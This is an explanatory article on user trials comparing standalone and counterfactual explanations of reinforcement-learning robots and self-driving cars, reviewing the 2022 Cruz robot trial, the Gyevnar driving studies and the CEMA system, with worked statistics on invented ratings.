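# Comparing Counterfactual and Standalone Explanations of Autonomous Systems in User Trials

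## Standalone and counterfactual explanations, and how a user trial compares them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions, such as a robot crossing a building, a self-driving car or a program that draws up hospital rosters. Many such systems use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns to choose the actions that earn the most. The resulting behaviour often puzzles the people it affects, and researchers in explainable AI develop and test ways to explain it. One basic choice is whether to explain only the action the system took or to compare it with something that did not happen. Researchers compare these options in user trials, where people read explanations of a system's behaviour and then rate them or answer questions that show what they have learned.

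### One action, three explanations

Take a small humanoid robot that has to cross several sections of floor to reach a table. From its starting position it can go left or right, and it goes left. Someone asks why. Here are three possible answers:

- Standalone: "I moved left because that gives a 95.8% chance of reaching the table."
- Changed-action counterfactual: "I moved left because that gives a 95.8% chance of reaching the table, while moving right would have given 89.7%."
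- Changed-circumstance counterfactual: "If a box had blocked the section to my left, I would have moved right."

The robot and both percentages come from *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022), which reports a trial in which people rated standalone and changed-action explanations. The box is made up because the trial had no changed-circumstance explanations.

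A standalone explanation answers "why did you do X?" and mentions only X. A counterfactual explanation refers to how things would have gone if something had been different, which can be the system's action or its circumstances. A changed-action counterfactual keeps the situation the same and states what would have followed, or how likely success would have been, had the system acted differently. A changed-circumstance counterfactual states what the system would have done in a different situation.

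In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compare two counterfactual explanations for a self-driving car stopping at a crossing. "Without the pedestrians, the car would not have stopped" removes the cause of the stop, while "Without stopping, the car would have hit the pedestrians" removes the stop itself to show the reason for it.

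The two kinds give a listener different information. A listener learns from the robot's changed-action sentence that going right was a decent option, about six percentage points worse, but not what would make the robot choose it. The sentence about the box gives one condition that would change the robot's choice, without indicating how good either route is. Because of this difference, a trial of one kind is weak evidence about the other.

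Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, change the agent's action. They force a simulated car to take its second-best action, let it drive by its own rules for a few more steps, and show the result beside what the car really did. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, change the agent's circumstances. Besides the features of the scene, they propose varying the agent's goal, its preference among objectives, outside events and the social expectations on it. In their example, a robot taxi on a long detour might explain that it is going to collect a second passenger, and that it would have taken the shorter road if its goal had been to deliver the first.

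### Contrastive questions and counterfactual statements

A contrastive question has the form "why X and not Y?", though the speaker may leave Y unstated. X is the fact, which actually happened, and Y is the foil. An honest answer need not say what would have happened under other conditions.

An explanation can be contrastive without being counterfactual. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, describes an agent programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). It wants coffee from the staff kitchen, which requires a staff card, so it fetches its own. If asked why it did not get a colleague's card instead, the agent would cite its belief that its own card was available and its preference for using its own card over someone else's. This answer is not counterfactual because both the belief and the preference are facts about the actual situation.

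The literature uses "counterfactual" and "contrastive" inconsistently. Amitai and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation by the question it answers, "why p rather than q?" In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) have a rostering program produce statements of the form "had it not, undesirable event X would have occurred". The paper calls these changed-action counterfactuals "contrastive". *ReasonX* (2026), a method for explaining classifiers, also uses "contrastive", but for a similar case that would have received a different prediction, which is a change of circumstance.

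In reinforcement learning, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a category of "counterfactual sequences" in which one or more actions differ, while *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) defines counterfactual methods by a similar state in which the agent would act differently. Part of the confusion arises when a system has only two possible outputs. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), the distinction between "why this one?" and "what would have changed it?" then blurs, because both questions involve the same single alternative. Anyone judging a trial therefore has to read the explanations that participants saw rather than rely on the label.

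### Why researchers expected counterfactuals to do better

The argument began in research on how people explain things to each other. In *A conversational model of causal explanation*, the psychologist Denis Hilton (1991) argued that every why-question implicitly asks why one thing happened rather than another. For example, the answer to why the United States dropped the atomic bomb on Japan in 1945 depends on the alternative. If the alternative is defeating Japan by conventional means, the answer is the number of people who would have died in an island-by-island campaign. If the alternative is bombing North Korea in 1951, the answer is that the United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear in 1945. The state of war with Japan was also a necessary condition, but it doesn't explain well why the United States used the bomb rather than conventional means, because the two countries are at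 war in both the real case and the imagined one. People take such shared conditions for granted and give as "the" explanation what differs between the cases.

The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in *Making a Difference* that many why-questions, though not all, are contrastive. Roughly, a good answer to one cites something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the case of the foil. If Johnson won a race on steroids, the steroids explain why he beat a clean rival but not why he beat another runner on steroids. Lipton also saw a practical benefit in contrastive questions. A complete list of causes would be little help to the owner of a car belching black smoke, since many of them also keep the engine running. Asking why the car smokes rather than runs normally points towards the fault.

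Miller's review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; journal version 2019) brought this work to AI researchers. Miller argued that people tend to ask about events that surprise them, so the foil is usually what they expected instead. Complete explanations demand too much of a listener, and a contrastive explanation should seem more intuitive and more valuable to a layperson.

Naming the foil also allows a shorter explanation. Without a foil, Winikoff's coffee agent needs six items to explain why it fetched its card, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out of her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to the shop's. When the questioner names the colleague's card as the alternative, two items remain. Merhout and Inclezan justify the same kind of omission by the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, under which speakers should give as much information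 as the exchange needs and keep it relevant.

Gajcin and Dusparic expected changed-circumstance counterfactuals to suit non-experts because they use high-level terms, change as few things as possible and can offer advice, such as what a rejected loan applicant could change in the next application. There is also psychological support for them. Miller describes an experiment in which Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they judged collisions between balls, and found that they followed the path a ball would have taken without the collision.

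Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, deny that every plain why-question implies a foil, because some people are just curious and want the unbroken chain of causes. Even when there is a foil, the explainer may guess it wrong. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. Similarly, someone who wonders why the robot moved at all gains nothing from hearing about the 89.7%.

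The argument from brevity does not apply to the robot either. Winikoff's foil shortens a long list, but the robot's standalone sentence had nothing to cut, and the changed-action version is longer. Miller's review also concluded that citing probabilities is less effective than citing causes, which counts against both of the robot's percentages. The expectation was reasonable, but it applied to answers that fit the listener's question, and including an alternative does not guarantee that fit.

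### The parts of a user trial

A trial needs situations, which are single episodes of system behaviour that participants see explained, such as the robot's move to the left. Researchers can present a situation in pictures, on video or in text, typically with the system's goal, the action it took and the question it was asked. Because researchers want to draw conclusions about explanations in general, the situations are a sample, just as the participants are.

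The trial then needs at least two explanations to compare. Whoever writes them decides whether to include an alternative and, separately, which quantity to quote. A Q-value is a learning agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking an action in a given state. It has no natural unit, so "moving left has a Q-value of 0.744" means little to someone who does not know the reward scheme. In the trial by Cruz and colleagues, a technical explanation gives a Q-value, and a probability-based explanation gives the chance of completing the task. Either type can be standalone or counterfactual.

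The researchers then recruit participants and assign explanations to them. Each person sees one type of explanation in a between-subjects design and every type in a within-subjects design. Random assignment matters in a between-subjects design because otherwise the people who saw counterfactuals might also differ from the rest in, say, patience or technical training, and researchers could mistake the effect of that difference for an effect of the explanation.

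The outcome measure is what the researchers record. It may be a rating, such as a score from 0 (not at all useful) to 10 (extremely useful), or a prediction test, in which participants say what the system would do in a new case. A rating measures participants' opinion of the explanation, which can be favorable even if the explanation taught them nothing. A prediction test checks whether the explanation gave them a working idea of the system. Finally, the researchers compare the outcomes for the different types of explanation and estimate how far chance could account for the difference.

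### The basic statistics on sixteen invented ratings

Suppose eight people rate the robot's standalone explanation from 0 to 10, and eight other people rate its changed-action explanation.

| Explanation | Invented ratings | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Changed-action counterfactual | 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 7 | 2 |

The mean is the sum of the ratings divided by their number, which is 40/8 = 5 for the standalone explanation and 56/8 = 7 for the counterfactual.

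The standard deviation (SD) is the typical distance of ratings from their mean. In both rows the distances are −3, −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their squares add up to 28. Dividing by seven, one fewer than the number of ratings, gives 4, and the SD is the square root of 4, which is 2.

The standard error is the typical error of an estimate, here of a mean or of the difference between two means. For a single mean it is the SD divided by the square root of the number of ratings: 2/√8, or about 0.71. For the difference between the groups it is √(0.71² + 0.71²), or 1.0. So the observed difference is 2 points, and another sixteen people from the same population could easily produce a difference a point higher or lower. (If the same eight people had rated both explanations, the analysis would start from each person's own difference, and the standard error would usually come out smaller.)

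A 95% confidence interval turns the standard error into a range, built so that over many repeated trials, 95% of the ranges would contain the true difference. For groups this small, the range extends 2.14 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −0.1 to 4.1. Because the range just barely includes zero, the data are consistent with no advantage for the counterfactual as well as with a large one.

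The p-value is another way to describe the same uncertainty. If the type of explanation made no difference to ratings, chance alone would produce a gap of 2 points or more, in either direction, about 7% of the time. The p-value is therefore 0.07, which misses the customary threshold of 0.05 for "statistical significance". This does not mean that there is a 7% probability that the explanations are equally good, and missing the threshold does not show that they are.

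The standardised difference is the gap between the means divided by the SD, which here is 2/2 = 1.0. It measures the effect relative to how much people vary, which allows comparison between trials that used different scales. A value of 1.0 is large, but the groups still overlap. Among the 64 possible pairs of one counterfactual and one standalone rating, the counterfactual rating is higher in 45, lower in 12 and the same in 7.

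With 32 people in each group and the same means and SDs, the standardised difference stays at 1.0, because it depends only on the means and SDs. The standard error of the difference halves to 0.5, the confidence interval narrows to between 1 and 3, and the p-value falls below 0.001. A small p-value can therefore come from a big effect or a big sample. The extra people reduce only the uncertainty from sampling people, because all 64 still rated explanations of one move by one robot.

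## The 2022 robot trial that compared the two

The claim that non-experts favour counterfactual explanations of a robot's actions comes from a trial that Cruz and colleagues presented in October 2022 at IROS, a robotics conference in Kyoto. People rated explanations of eight moves by robots. The trial mainly tested whether people who know little about machine learning find an explanation more useful when it gives the chance of completing the task than when it gives a Q-value. The comparison of counterfactual with standalone explanations was a secondary analysis.

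### Four settings and eight moves

The simplest setting is an island divided into a grid, where a robot moves north, south, east or west to reach a green square. In the second, a simulated humanoid robot crosses several rooms to reach a table, and a wrong turn in one of the middle rooms takes it off the map and ends the attempt. In the third, a simulated robot arm sorts six objects by colour, putting red ones on a table to its right and blue ones on a table to its left. The last repeats the navigation task on a real floor with a Nao, the small humanoid robot from the earlier example, and participants watched it on video.

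Cruz and colleagues chose two moves in each setting. After one move, the robot gave a standalone answer to a direct question, such as "why did you move to the right?" After the other, it gave a changed-action answer to a contrastive question that named the foil, such as why it had not moved to the right. Each answer came in a technical version and a probability-based version, which the paper calls "human-like".

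For the simulated humanoid's first move, the technical standalone answer was "I moved to the right because it has a Q-value of 0.621". The probability-based version ended instead with "an 89.7% probability of reaching the table". When the Nao went left, its technical answer began "I did not move to the right" and gave Q-values of 0.621 for moving right and 0.744 for moving left. The probability-based version replaced these with probabilities of 89.7% and 95.8%. Both answers started with the action the robot rejected because the question was about that action.

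| Setting | Move explained | Explanation | Q-values quoted | Chances quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island | East | Standalone | −0.411 | 65.6% |
| Island | South, not east | Changed-action | 0.181 against −0.998 | 73.6% against 0% |
| Simulated navigation | Right | Standalone | 0.621 | 89.7% |
| Simulated navigation | Straight, not right | Changed-action | 1 against −1 | 100% against 0% |
| Sorting arm | Right | Standalone | 0.237 | 55.1% |
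| Sorting arm | Grab an object, not left | Changed-action | 0.465 against 0.161 | 60.8% against 38.4% |
| Real Nao | Straight | Standalone | 1 | 100% |
| Real Nao | Left, not right | Changed-action | 0.744 against 0.621 | 95.8% against 89.7% |

### Where the percentages came from

Most reinforcement-learning agents store Q-values and have no estimate of their chance of success, so the group first had to find ways to produce one. In *Memory-Based Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew (2019) gave an agent in a simulated grid world a record of its past moves. *Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) added two methods that need less memory.

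The memory-based method counts. For each action in each state, the agent keeps the number of times it has taken that action (Tₜ) and the number of times it did so in an attempt that ended at the goal (Tₛ):

P = Tₛ / Tₜ

If an agent has gone left from the starting room 100 times and reached the table on 90 of those attempts, it reports a 90% success rate. The count covers all of training, so early mistakes still lower the figure after the agent has stopped making them. The record also grows with every attempt, so the method can't be used for tasks with very many possible states.

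The learning-based method keeps a running estimate for each action and corrects it after every step:

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α[φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

Here s and a are the current state and action, s′ and a′ are the next ones, and α is the learning rate, which scales each correction. The success flag φ is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. Suppose the estimate for the current action is 0.5, the estimate for the next is 0.8, and the task is still running. With a learning rate of 0.3, which the group used for navigation, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.59. Success at the end of the route gradually raises the estimates for the steps that lead there.

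The introspection-based method needs no extra record, because it converts the Q-value directly. Agents of this kind discount future rewards, so a final reward R that lies n actions away is worth about R × γⁿ now, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Given Q and R, one can work backwards to n, the agent's approximate distance from the reward. The group then rescaled that distance to run from 0 to 1, which simplifies to:

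P = ½ × log₁₀(Q / R) + 1

Any result below 0 becomes 0, and any above 1 becomes 1. The 2020 version also multiplies the result by 1 − σ, where σ is the chance that an action does not go as intended. The 2022 paper omits this factor.

For the move to the right in the navigation task, Q is 0.621 and the final reward is 1. The logarithm of 0.621 is −0.207, half of that is −0.103, and adding 1 gives 0.897, or 89.7%. With the group's discount factor of 0.9, this Q-value corresponds to a distance of about four and a half actions, and each further action lowers the result by about 2.3 percentage points.

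The 89.7% is therefore a distance expressed as a percentage, calculated without counting successes or failures. The group chose the formula's constants to make its curve resemble those of the other two methods, and it roughly does on the navigation task. In the 2020 paper by Cruz and colleagues, the mean squared error between the introspection-based and memory-based figures ranged from 0.0065 to 0.0095, depending on the action. Taking square roots gives a typical disagreement of 8 to 10 percentage points, which is more than the 6 points between the Nao's two options.

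The methods can disagree after training too. Portugal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Explainable Goal-Driven Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous Simulated Environment*, applied two of them to a car-racing game. By the end of training, the learning-based method estimated the average chance of finishing the track at about 75%, and the introspection-based method at 62%. Both methods had needed changes to work in the game. The learning-based method learned from the game's rewards instead of the success flag, which had left its estimate stuck at 0.6.

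The formula also cannot handle negative Q-values, because it takes a logarithm. Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022), in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, therefore shifted and rescaled the values before applying it. They warn that the formula may then give a high chance of success for an agent that has failed to learn its task, because the rescaling puts the agent's best Q-value near the top of the range even if that value is poor.

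### Pairs of numbers that do not match

The trial's percentages came from the memory-based and introspection-based methods. At least one published pair of numbers does not fit the introspection formula. A Q-value of 0.744 should give 93.6%, but the Nao robot's answer gives 95.8%. The group had already published the same pair in 2020.

The full reward for the sorting arm is 3, with 0.4 for each of the first five objects and 1 for the last. The formula then gives 59.5% for grabbing an object and 36.5% for moving left, compared with the reported 60.8% and 38.4%. For moving right, it gives 44.9%, but the reported figure is 55.1%. These last two figures add up to 100%, so the reported one may be the amount the formula subtracts from 1 rather than the result.

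The island numbers come from the memory-based method and have a different problem, a missing minus sign. Cruz's (2023) slides, *Explainable Robotics Systems in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, give the original grid-world values, all for a single state. In that state, the action with a 73.6% chance of success has a Q-value of −0.181, but the trial's answer gives it as 0.181.

These errors probably made little difference to people who could not interpret a Q-value. But because of them, the technical and probability-based versions of an answer do not always contain the same information, so anyone reusing the material should recompute the numbers first.

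### What participants did

Cruz and colleagues recruited 228 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They accepted only workers with the site's "master" status and an approval rate of at least 95%, and paid each $2.50 for a survey they expected to take 12 minutes. About a fifth of the participants finished in under five minutes. The researchers suspected them of answering carelessly and dropped them, which left 183.

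Every participant saw all eight moves. For each move, they read about the robot's goal and possible actions, saw the situation before and after the move, and read the question and the robot's answer. They then rated the answer's usefulness on a single item, from 0 to 10.

Participants saw either the technical or the probability-based version of each answer, chosen at random for each move, so the same person could see a Q-value in one answer and a percentage in the next. Each move had a fixed type of answer, either standalone or changed-action, so everyone rated four of each kind, and the two kinds always explained different moves. The settings came in a fixed order from the island to the Nao, with the two moves in each setting in random order.

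Before starting, participants rated their own expertise in machine learning from 0 (beginner) to 10 (expert), and the average was 3.29 (SD 2.96). The researchers called the 84 people who answered 0, 1 or 2 non-experts and the 22 who answered 8, 9 or 10 experts. By Cruz and colleagues' counts for each level, the other 77 people fall into neither group. In a separate question, 33 participants reported professional experience in machine learning, so at least 11 of them are outside the expert group.

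### The ratings

| Group and wording | Standalone: mean (SD) | Changed-action: mean (SD) | Both together: mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, technical | 1.38 (2.15) | 2.50 (2.68) | 1.94 (2.49) |
| Non-experts, probability-based | 7.25 (2.93) | 7.88 (2.63) | 7.56 (2.80) |
| Experts, technical | 7.41 (2.06) | 7.26 (2.08) | 7.33 (2.06) |
| Experts, probability-based | 8.58 (1.16) | 8.15 (1.17) | 8.36 (1.18) |

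The first two rows show the reported preference for counterfactuals. Non-experts rated changed-action answers 0.63 points higher than standalone ones when the answers included percentages, and 1.12 points higher when they included Q-values. Experts rated changed-action answers slightly lower than standalone ones, by 0.43 and 0.15 points.

The choice of quantity mattered far more to non-experts. They rated percentages 5.62 points higher than Q-values, about nine times the gain from adding an alternative to a percentage. Even with an alternative added, Q-value explanations averaged only 2.50. Experts, who could presumably understand both, rated percentages about one point higher.

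Cruz and colleagues conclude from these figures that the probability of success is a suitable basis for explaining a robot's behaviour to non-experts, and that non-experts favour changed-action counterfactuals while experts favour standalone explanations. At one point they write that experts preferred "standalone, technical explanations". Their table of means contradicts the word "technical", because the experts' highest average, 8.58, was for standalone answers with percentages. They describe this result correctly in the paper's conclusion.

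They also conclude that people agreed more about the probability-based answers. They base this on plots of all 183 participants' ratings, where the middle half spans a narrower range for percentages than for Q-values in all eight situations. Among non-experts, however, the standard deviation is slightly larger for percentages (2.80 against 2.49).

The group's later accounts of the trial emphasize its results on probabilities. Schroeter and colleagues cite its finding that non-experts consider probabilities more useful than Q-values in both standalone and counterfactual explanations. In the conclusions of a slide presentation, Cruz writes that non-experts generally accept probability-based explanations well, but does not mention a preference for counterfactuals.

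### What the significance tests compared

The paper reports sixteen t-tests, one for each version of each of the eight answers. A t-test of this kind checks whether an average differs from a fixed number by more than chance would explain. Its t-score is the difference divided by the standard error. Cruz and colleagues compared each average with 5, the midpoint of the scale, because they reasoned that random ratings would average about 5.

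All sixteen results were statistically significant, and the largest p-value was about 0.006. In every situation, participants on average rated the technical answers below the midpoint of 5 (t-scores from −2.81 to −9.06) and the probability-based answers above it (4.80 to 24.79). No test compares the two wordings directly, but these results are good evidence that people preferred the probability-based answers.

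The same tests do not show whether ratings of standalone and changed-action explanations differ, because within each wording both kinds fall on the same side of 5. Both kinds could have averaged exactly 7 and still differed significantly from 5. The paper therefore reports the gap between 7.25 and 7.88 without testing whether chance could have produced it.

### Limits the researchers acknowledge

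Participants watched the robots but did not work with them, so Cruz and colleagues accept that usefulness may not have been participants' main concern. They decided against a longer, more hands-on task because it would have cost more per person, reduced the number of participants and made people impatient by the later settings.

All the explanations were also goal-driven, meaning they justified an action by how well it served the goal. The researchers think a complete explanation should refer to the robot's surroundings as well, and that non-experts should also rate explanations that combine the two. They call trust the ultimate goal of an explanation but did not measure it. For later work, they planned in-person trials, a validated questionnaire with several items, and questions to test whether people understood the explanation.

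Two of the group's earlier papers raise further doubts. Cruz and colleagues had already tried both wordings on a real robot with a single user. They expected people to follow either wording more easily when the robot was one step from the table, and they thought seeing one situation might affect how people judged the next. In the 2022 trial, two of the eight moves were final steps of this kind, one with a standalone answer and one with a changed-action answer.

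The other doubt is about tasks where the options are nearly equal. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task* (Ayala, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) applied the introspection formula to an agent playing the arcade game Space Invaders. The agent's six possible opening actions all had chances of success between 67.8% and 68.8%, perhaps because a good sequence of play can start from any of them. Ayala and colleagues concluded that figures this close would be hard to use in counterfactual explanations. The narrowest gap in the 2022 trial was the Nao's 6 percentage points, and in two of the four changed-action answers the rejected action had no chance of success.

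## Choosing which counterfactual to test, and against what

In the 2022 robot trial, every counterfactual described what would have followed from a different action, and non-experts rated these explanations slightly above standalone ones. In April 2025, however, Gyevnar and colleagues reported that people rated counterfactual explanations of self-driving cars below both alternatives. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups tested different counterfactuals against different standalone explanations.

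### Fourteen driving situations and four prompts

A standalone explanation can be purpose-based or mechanistic. A purpose-based explanation, which the paper calls "teleological", describes what an action was for, as in "she opened the door to let her friends in". A mechanistic explanation cites the events that led to it, as in "the door opened because she kicked it". Most explanation software produces the mechanistic kind.

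Gyevnar and colleagues suspected that people would prefer purposes, even for a machine. People often treat a complicated system as if it had goals and beliefs, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called taking the intentional stance. Purposes also tend to stay the same when circumstances change. Someone who means to drive home will take another road if the usual one is closed. However, people in earlier trials, such as Celar and Byrne's on drink-driving limits, had found counterfactuals more satisfying than causes, though those trials used very simple algorithms.

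The researchers made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, each with one blue car. In one, the blue car slows for a right turn because a building blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians. In another, it brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road. For the first study, 54 people in the United States each watched seven of the animations, learned where the blue car was heading, and responded to four prompts about each one.

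| Type | Prompt | Usable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Describe the actions of the blue car" | 361 |
| Purpose-based | Explain why the car, given its goal, "took these actions over different actions" | 350 |
| Mechanistic | Explain how the car "was influenced in the scenario" to act as it did | 339 |
| Counterfactual | "Describe changes to the scenario so that the blue vehicle takes different actions" | 297 |

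The counterfactual prompt produced the fewest usable responses. Some people could not think of any change that would make the car act differently, especially when it slowed for a sharp bend or braked hard to merge behind a truck.

In the second study, 382 other people each watched one animation and rated 13 responses to it. The researchers excluded the descriptive responses, leaving 986, and collected 5,222 sets of ratings, about five per response. On five-point scales, participants rated whether each response was a satisfying, complete and sufficiently detailed explanation of the car's behaviour. These three scores were so closely correlated (above 0.8) that the researchers averaged them into a single measure of quality. Participants also answered a separate question about whether the explanation helped them judge when to trust the car.

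Participants also scored how far each explanation dealt with the car's goals, with other road users, and with the road layout or traffic laws. In this report, "perceived purpose" means the first score, which the researchers call "perceived teleology".

### How far behind the counterfactuals came

The analysis used mixed-effects regression, which estimates the effect of explanation type while accounting for generous raters, well-written responses and easy situations. Each slope below is the estimated difference between one explanation type and the counterfactual responses.

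| Type, against counterfactual | Quality: slope (95% interval) | Trust: slope (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.14) | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.08) |
| Purpose-based | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09) |

The gaps in quality are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. The gap is a tenth of a point if the slopes are in points on the five-point scale, or at most about a fifth of a standard deviation if they are in standardised units, and the paper does not report which. The evidence on trust is weaker still, and for purpose-based responses the interval includes zero.

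The abstract correctly states that people considered purpose-based explanations better than counterfactual ones, but they rated explanations from the mechanistic prompt just as highly as the purpose-based ones.

Length does not explain why counterfactual responses were rated lower than standalone ones. Raters preferred longer explanations, and counterfactual responses were the longest, at about 25 words on average. But extra words raised the ratings of counterfactual responses less than those of the other two types. When the researchers controlled for several measures of linguistic complexity, both standalone types were still rated higher.

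The lead also seems to have been similar in all 14 situations. Letting the effect of explanation type vary between situations did not improve the statistical model's AIC, a measure of fit that penalizes complexity and is better when lower. The model with a varying effect scored 15,070, and the simpler model scored 15,060.

The strongest evidence for purposes comes from the content scores. Gyevnar and colleagues predicted quality from all of them together, then removed one at a time to see how much worse the model fitted:

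| Score removed | AIC for quality | AIC for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived purpose | 14,262 | 14,712 |
| Road layout or traffic laws | 14,139 | 14,633 |
| Other road users | 14,108 | 14,577 |

Perceived purpose was the best of these predictors for both quality and trust, because removing it weakened the model most. The link was about equally strong for all three types, so counterfactual responses also tended to get higher ratings when they mentioned what the car was trying to do.

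This part of the evidence is correlational, though. The same person rated an explanation's purpose and its quality within minutes, and someone who likes an explanation may rate it highly on every item. The researchers randomised which responses people saw, but did not add or remove a purpose while keeping the rest of a response the same.

They also told half the writers in the first study that the blue car was self-driving and called it a "car" to the rest. This made no detectable difference to quality or perceived purpose, and they conclude that people are as willing to attribute goals to a machine as to a driver. But the questions in the second study all referred to a self-driving car, so the comparison tests the effect of the writers' beliefs about the car, not the raters'.

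### What the counterfactual prompt asked for

The counterfactual prompt asked for changed-circumstance counterfactuals, in which the scenario itself differs. Gyevnar and colleagues chose this kind deliberately because they expected it to have little to do with purpose. The purpose-based prompt asked why the car took these actions "over different actions", which is a contrastive question with an unstated foil. The researchers say they worded it this way to direct attention to cases where the car acts differently. The counterfactual prompt's poor result therefore applies to one kind of counterfactual, and one of the explanation types that beat it was itself partly contrastive.

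The counterfactual prompt asked people what could be different, not for an explanation, and told them that the car's new actions need not be the best ones. The raters then judged each response as an explanation of why the car "behaved as it did". Only the counterfactual responses were judged on a question their prompt had not asked, so a response could answer the prompt well and still be a poor explanation.

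The researchers told the writers where the car was going but did not tell the raters, so a response that mentioned the car's goal may have told raters something they didn't know. In the robot trial, participants read about the robot's goal before they saw any explanation, and an explanation that states the goal may be less useful to people who already know it.

The prompts did not fully control what people wrote, so the counterfactual group contained different kinds of counterfactual. The paper prints three counterfactual responses to the pedestrian animation. The highest rated (4.33 out of 5) changes the circumstances: with no pedestrians, the car could have sped up straight away. The other two change the action, including "The car could have just kept going maybe hitting the people walking", which scored 2.13. These examples are not evidence of which kind people preferred, since the paper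 prints high-, middling- and low-rated responses for every type of explanation.

The other groups were mixtures as well. Raters judged that 719 of the 986 responses (73%) combined at least two types of explanation. Even 38% of the descriptive responses contained phrases expressing purpose, such as "wait to" or "in order to". The researchers argue that this mixing reflects how people really explain things. It also makes the prompts harder to compare, and may be one reason the gaps between them were so small.

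### How far this fits with the robot trial

The earlier pedestrian example shows why the kind of counterfactual matters. The changed-circumstance version (no pedestrians, no stop) identifies what triggered the stop but leaves the listener to work out why pedestrians matter. The changed-action version describes the collision that stopping avoided, which shows how this kind of counterfactual can convey a purpose without stating it.

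The robot trial's changed-action answers described how well the alternative would have served the robot's goal, for example that moving right would have given an 89.7% chance of reaching the table. Their content is closer to the purpose-based responses that did well in the driving study than to the counterfactuals that did badly there. Non-experts could easily like the kind of counterfactual used in the robot trial and dislike the kind used in the driving study, so the two results are compatible.

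But the driving study does not confirm the robot result either. In the robot study, the standalone answers with percentages also mentioned the table, so people already had a purpose for the action, and the changed-action answers added an alternative action. The driving study mostly compared explanations that gave a purpose with explanations that did not. Neither trial compared a changed-action counterfactual with a purpose-based explanation of the same action.

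The purpose-based prompt kept an advantage over the counterfactual prompt even when the analysis controlled for perceived purpose. This suggests that something else about the counterfactual responses also put people off, perhaps their convoluted sentences or their failure to answer "why".

A follow-up would be easy, because the researchers have published all the responses and ratings as the HEADD dataset (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions). Someone could sort the 297 counterfactual responses by whether they change the action or the circumstances, and compare the ratings. The result would be rough, with perhaps 20 responses per situation and some of them mixing the two, but it would directly address the question.

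### CEMA and the human baseline

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a program that explains a self-driving car's decisions by simulating counterfactual worlds. This earlier study compared CEMA's explanations with the best that people had written.

Suppose a car changes lanes after another vehicle cuts in front of it and slows down, and a passenger asks why. CEMA rewinds the traffic to a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 ways events could have continued. To find the purpose, it compares the car's average results, such as time to the destination, between runs with and without the lane change. To find mechanistic causes, it fits a statistical model that predicts the lane change from what the other vehicles do. A grammar program then turns the most important factor into a sentence.

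CEMA always uses counterfactuals to work out its answers, but the answers often contain none. Its answer to "Why will you change lanes?" is "It will decrease the time to goal", which is a standalone, purpose-based explanation. When asked "Why aren't you going straight?", it answers that going straight would take longer, which is a changed-action counterfactual. If a passenger asks what the car would have done had another vehicle behaved differently, the answer is a changed-circumstance counterfactual. Trial participants react to the sentence they read, so a trial of a counterfactual method does not necessarily test counterfactual explanations.

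In the trial, 200 people in the United States watched animations of driving situations and rated 10 explanations for each on a five-point scale. The explanations came from a pool of 30 per situation, with five by CEMA and 25 by people, which were the highest-rated human explanations in the HEADD collection. The researchers put CEMA's explanations in bold for half the participants and told them where those explanations came from.

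The researchers conclude that people rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as the human ones, and significantly higher when the explanations were unlabeled. The regression coefficients support the first claim but not the second. When labels told participants which explanations came from the car, CEMA's explanations averaged about 3.3 and the human ones about 3.15. Without labels, both averaged about 3.1.

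Half the participants answered nine questions about their trust in self-driving cars before rating any explanations, and half answered them afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher among those who answered afterwards (standard error 0.05, p < 0.05). Everyone rated a mixture of CEMA's and people's explanations, so either kind could have produced the gain. The analysis treated each person's nine answers as independent, which probably makes the standard error too small. People who gave CEMA's explanations high ratings trusted self-driving cars more, but they may have done so before the study.

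Trust stayed low in any case. Several participants said they wanted the car to drive more cautiously, and Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that an explanation of a risky but efficient manoeuvre must first overcome that wariness.

The trial doesn't test whether counterfactual explanations beat standalone ones, because CEMA's output includes both. Its comparator is still worth copying, because matching the best of several hundred human-written explanations is a much stronger result than beating one sentence the researchers wrote themselves.

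### Choosing the comparison

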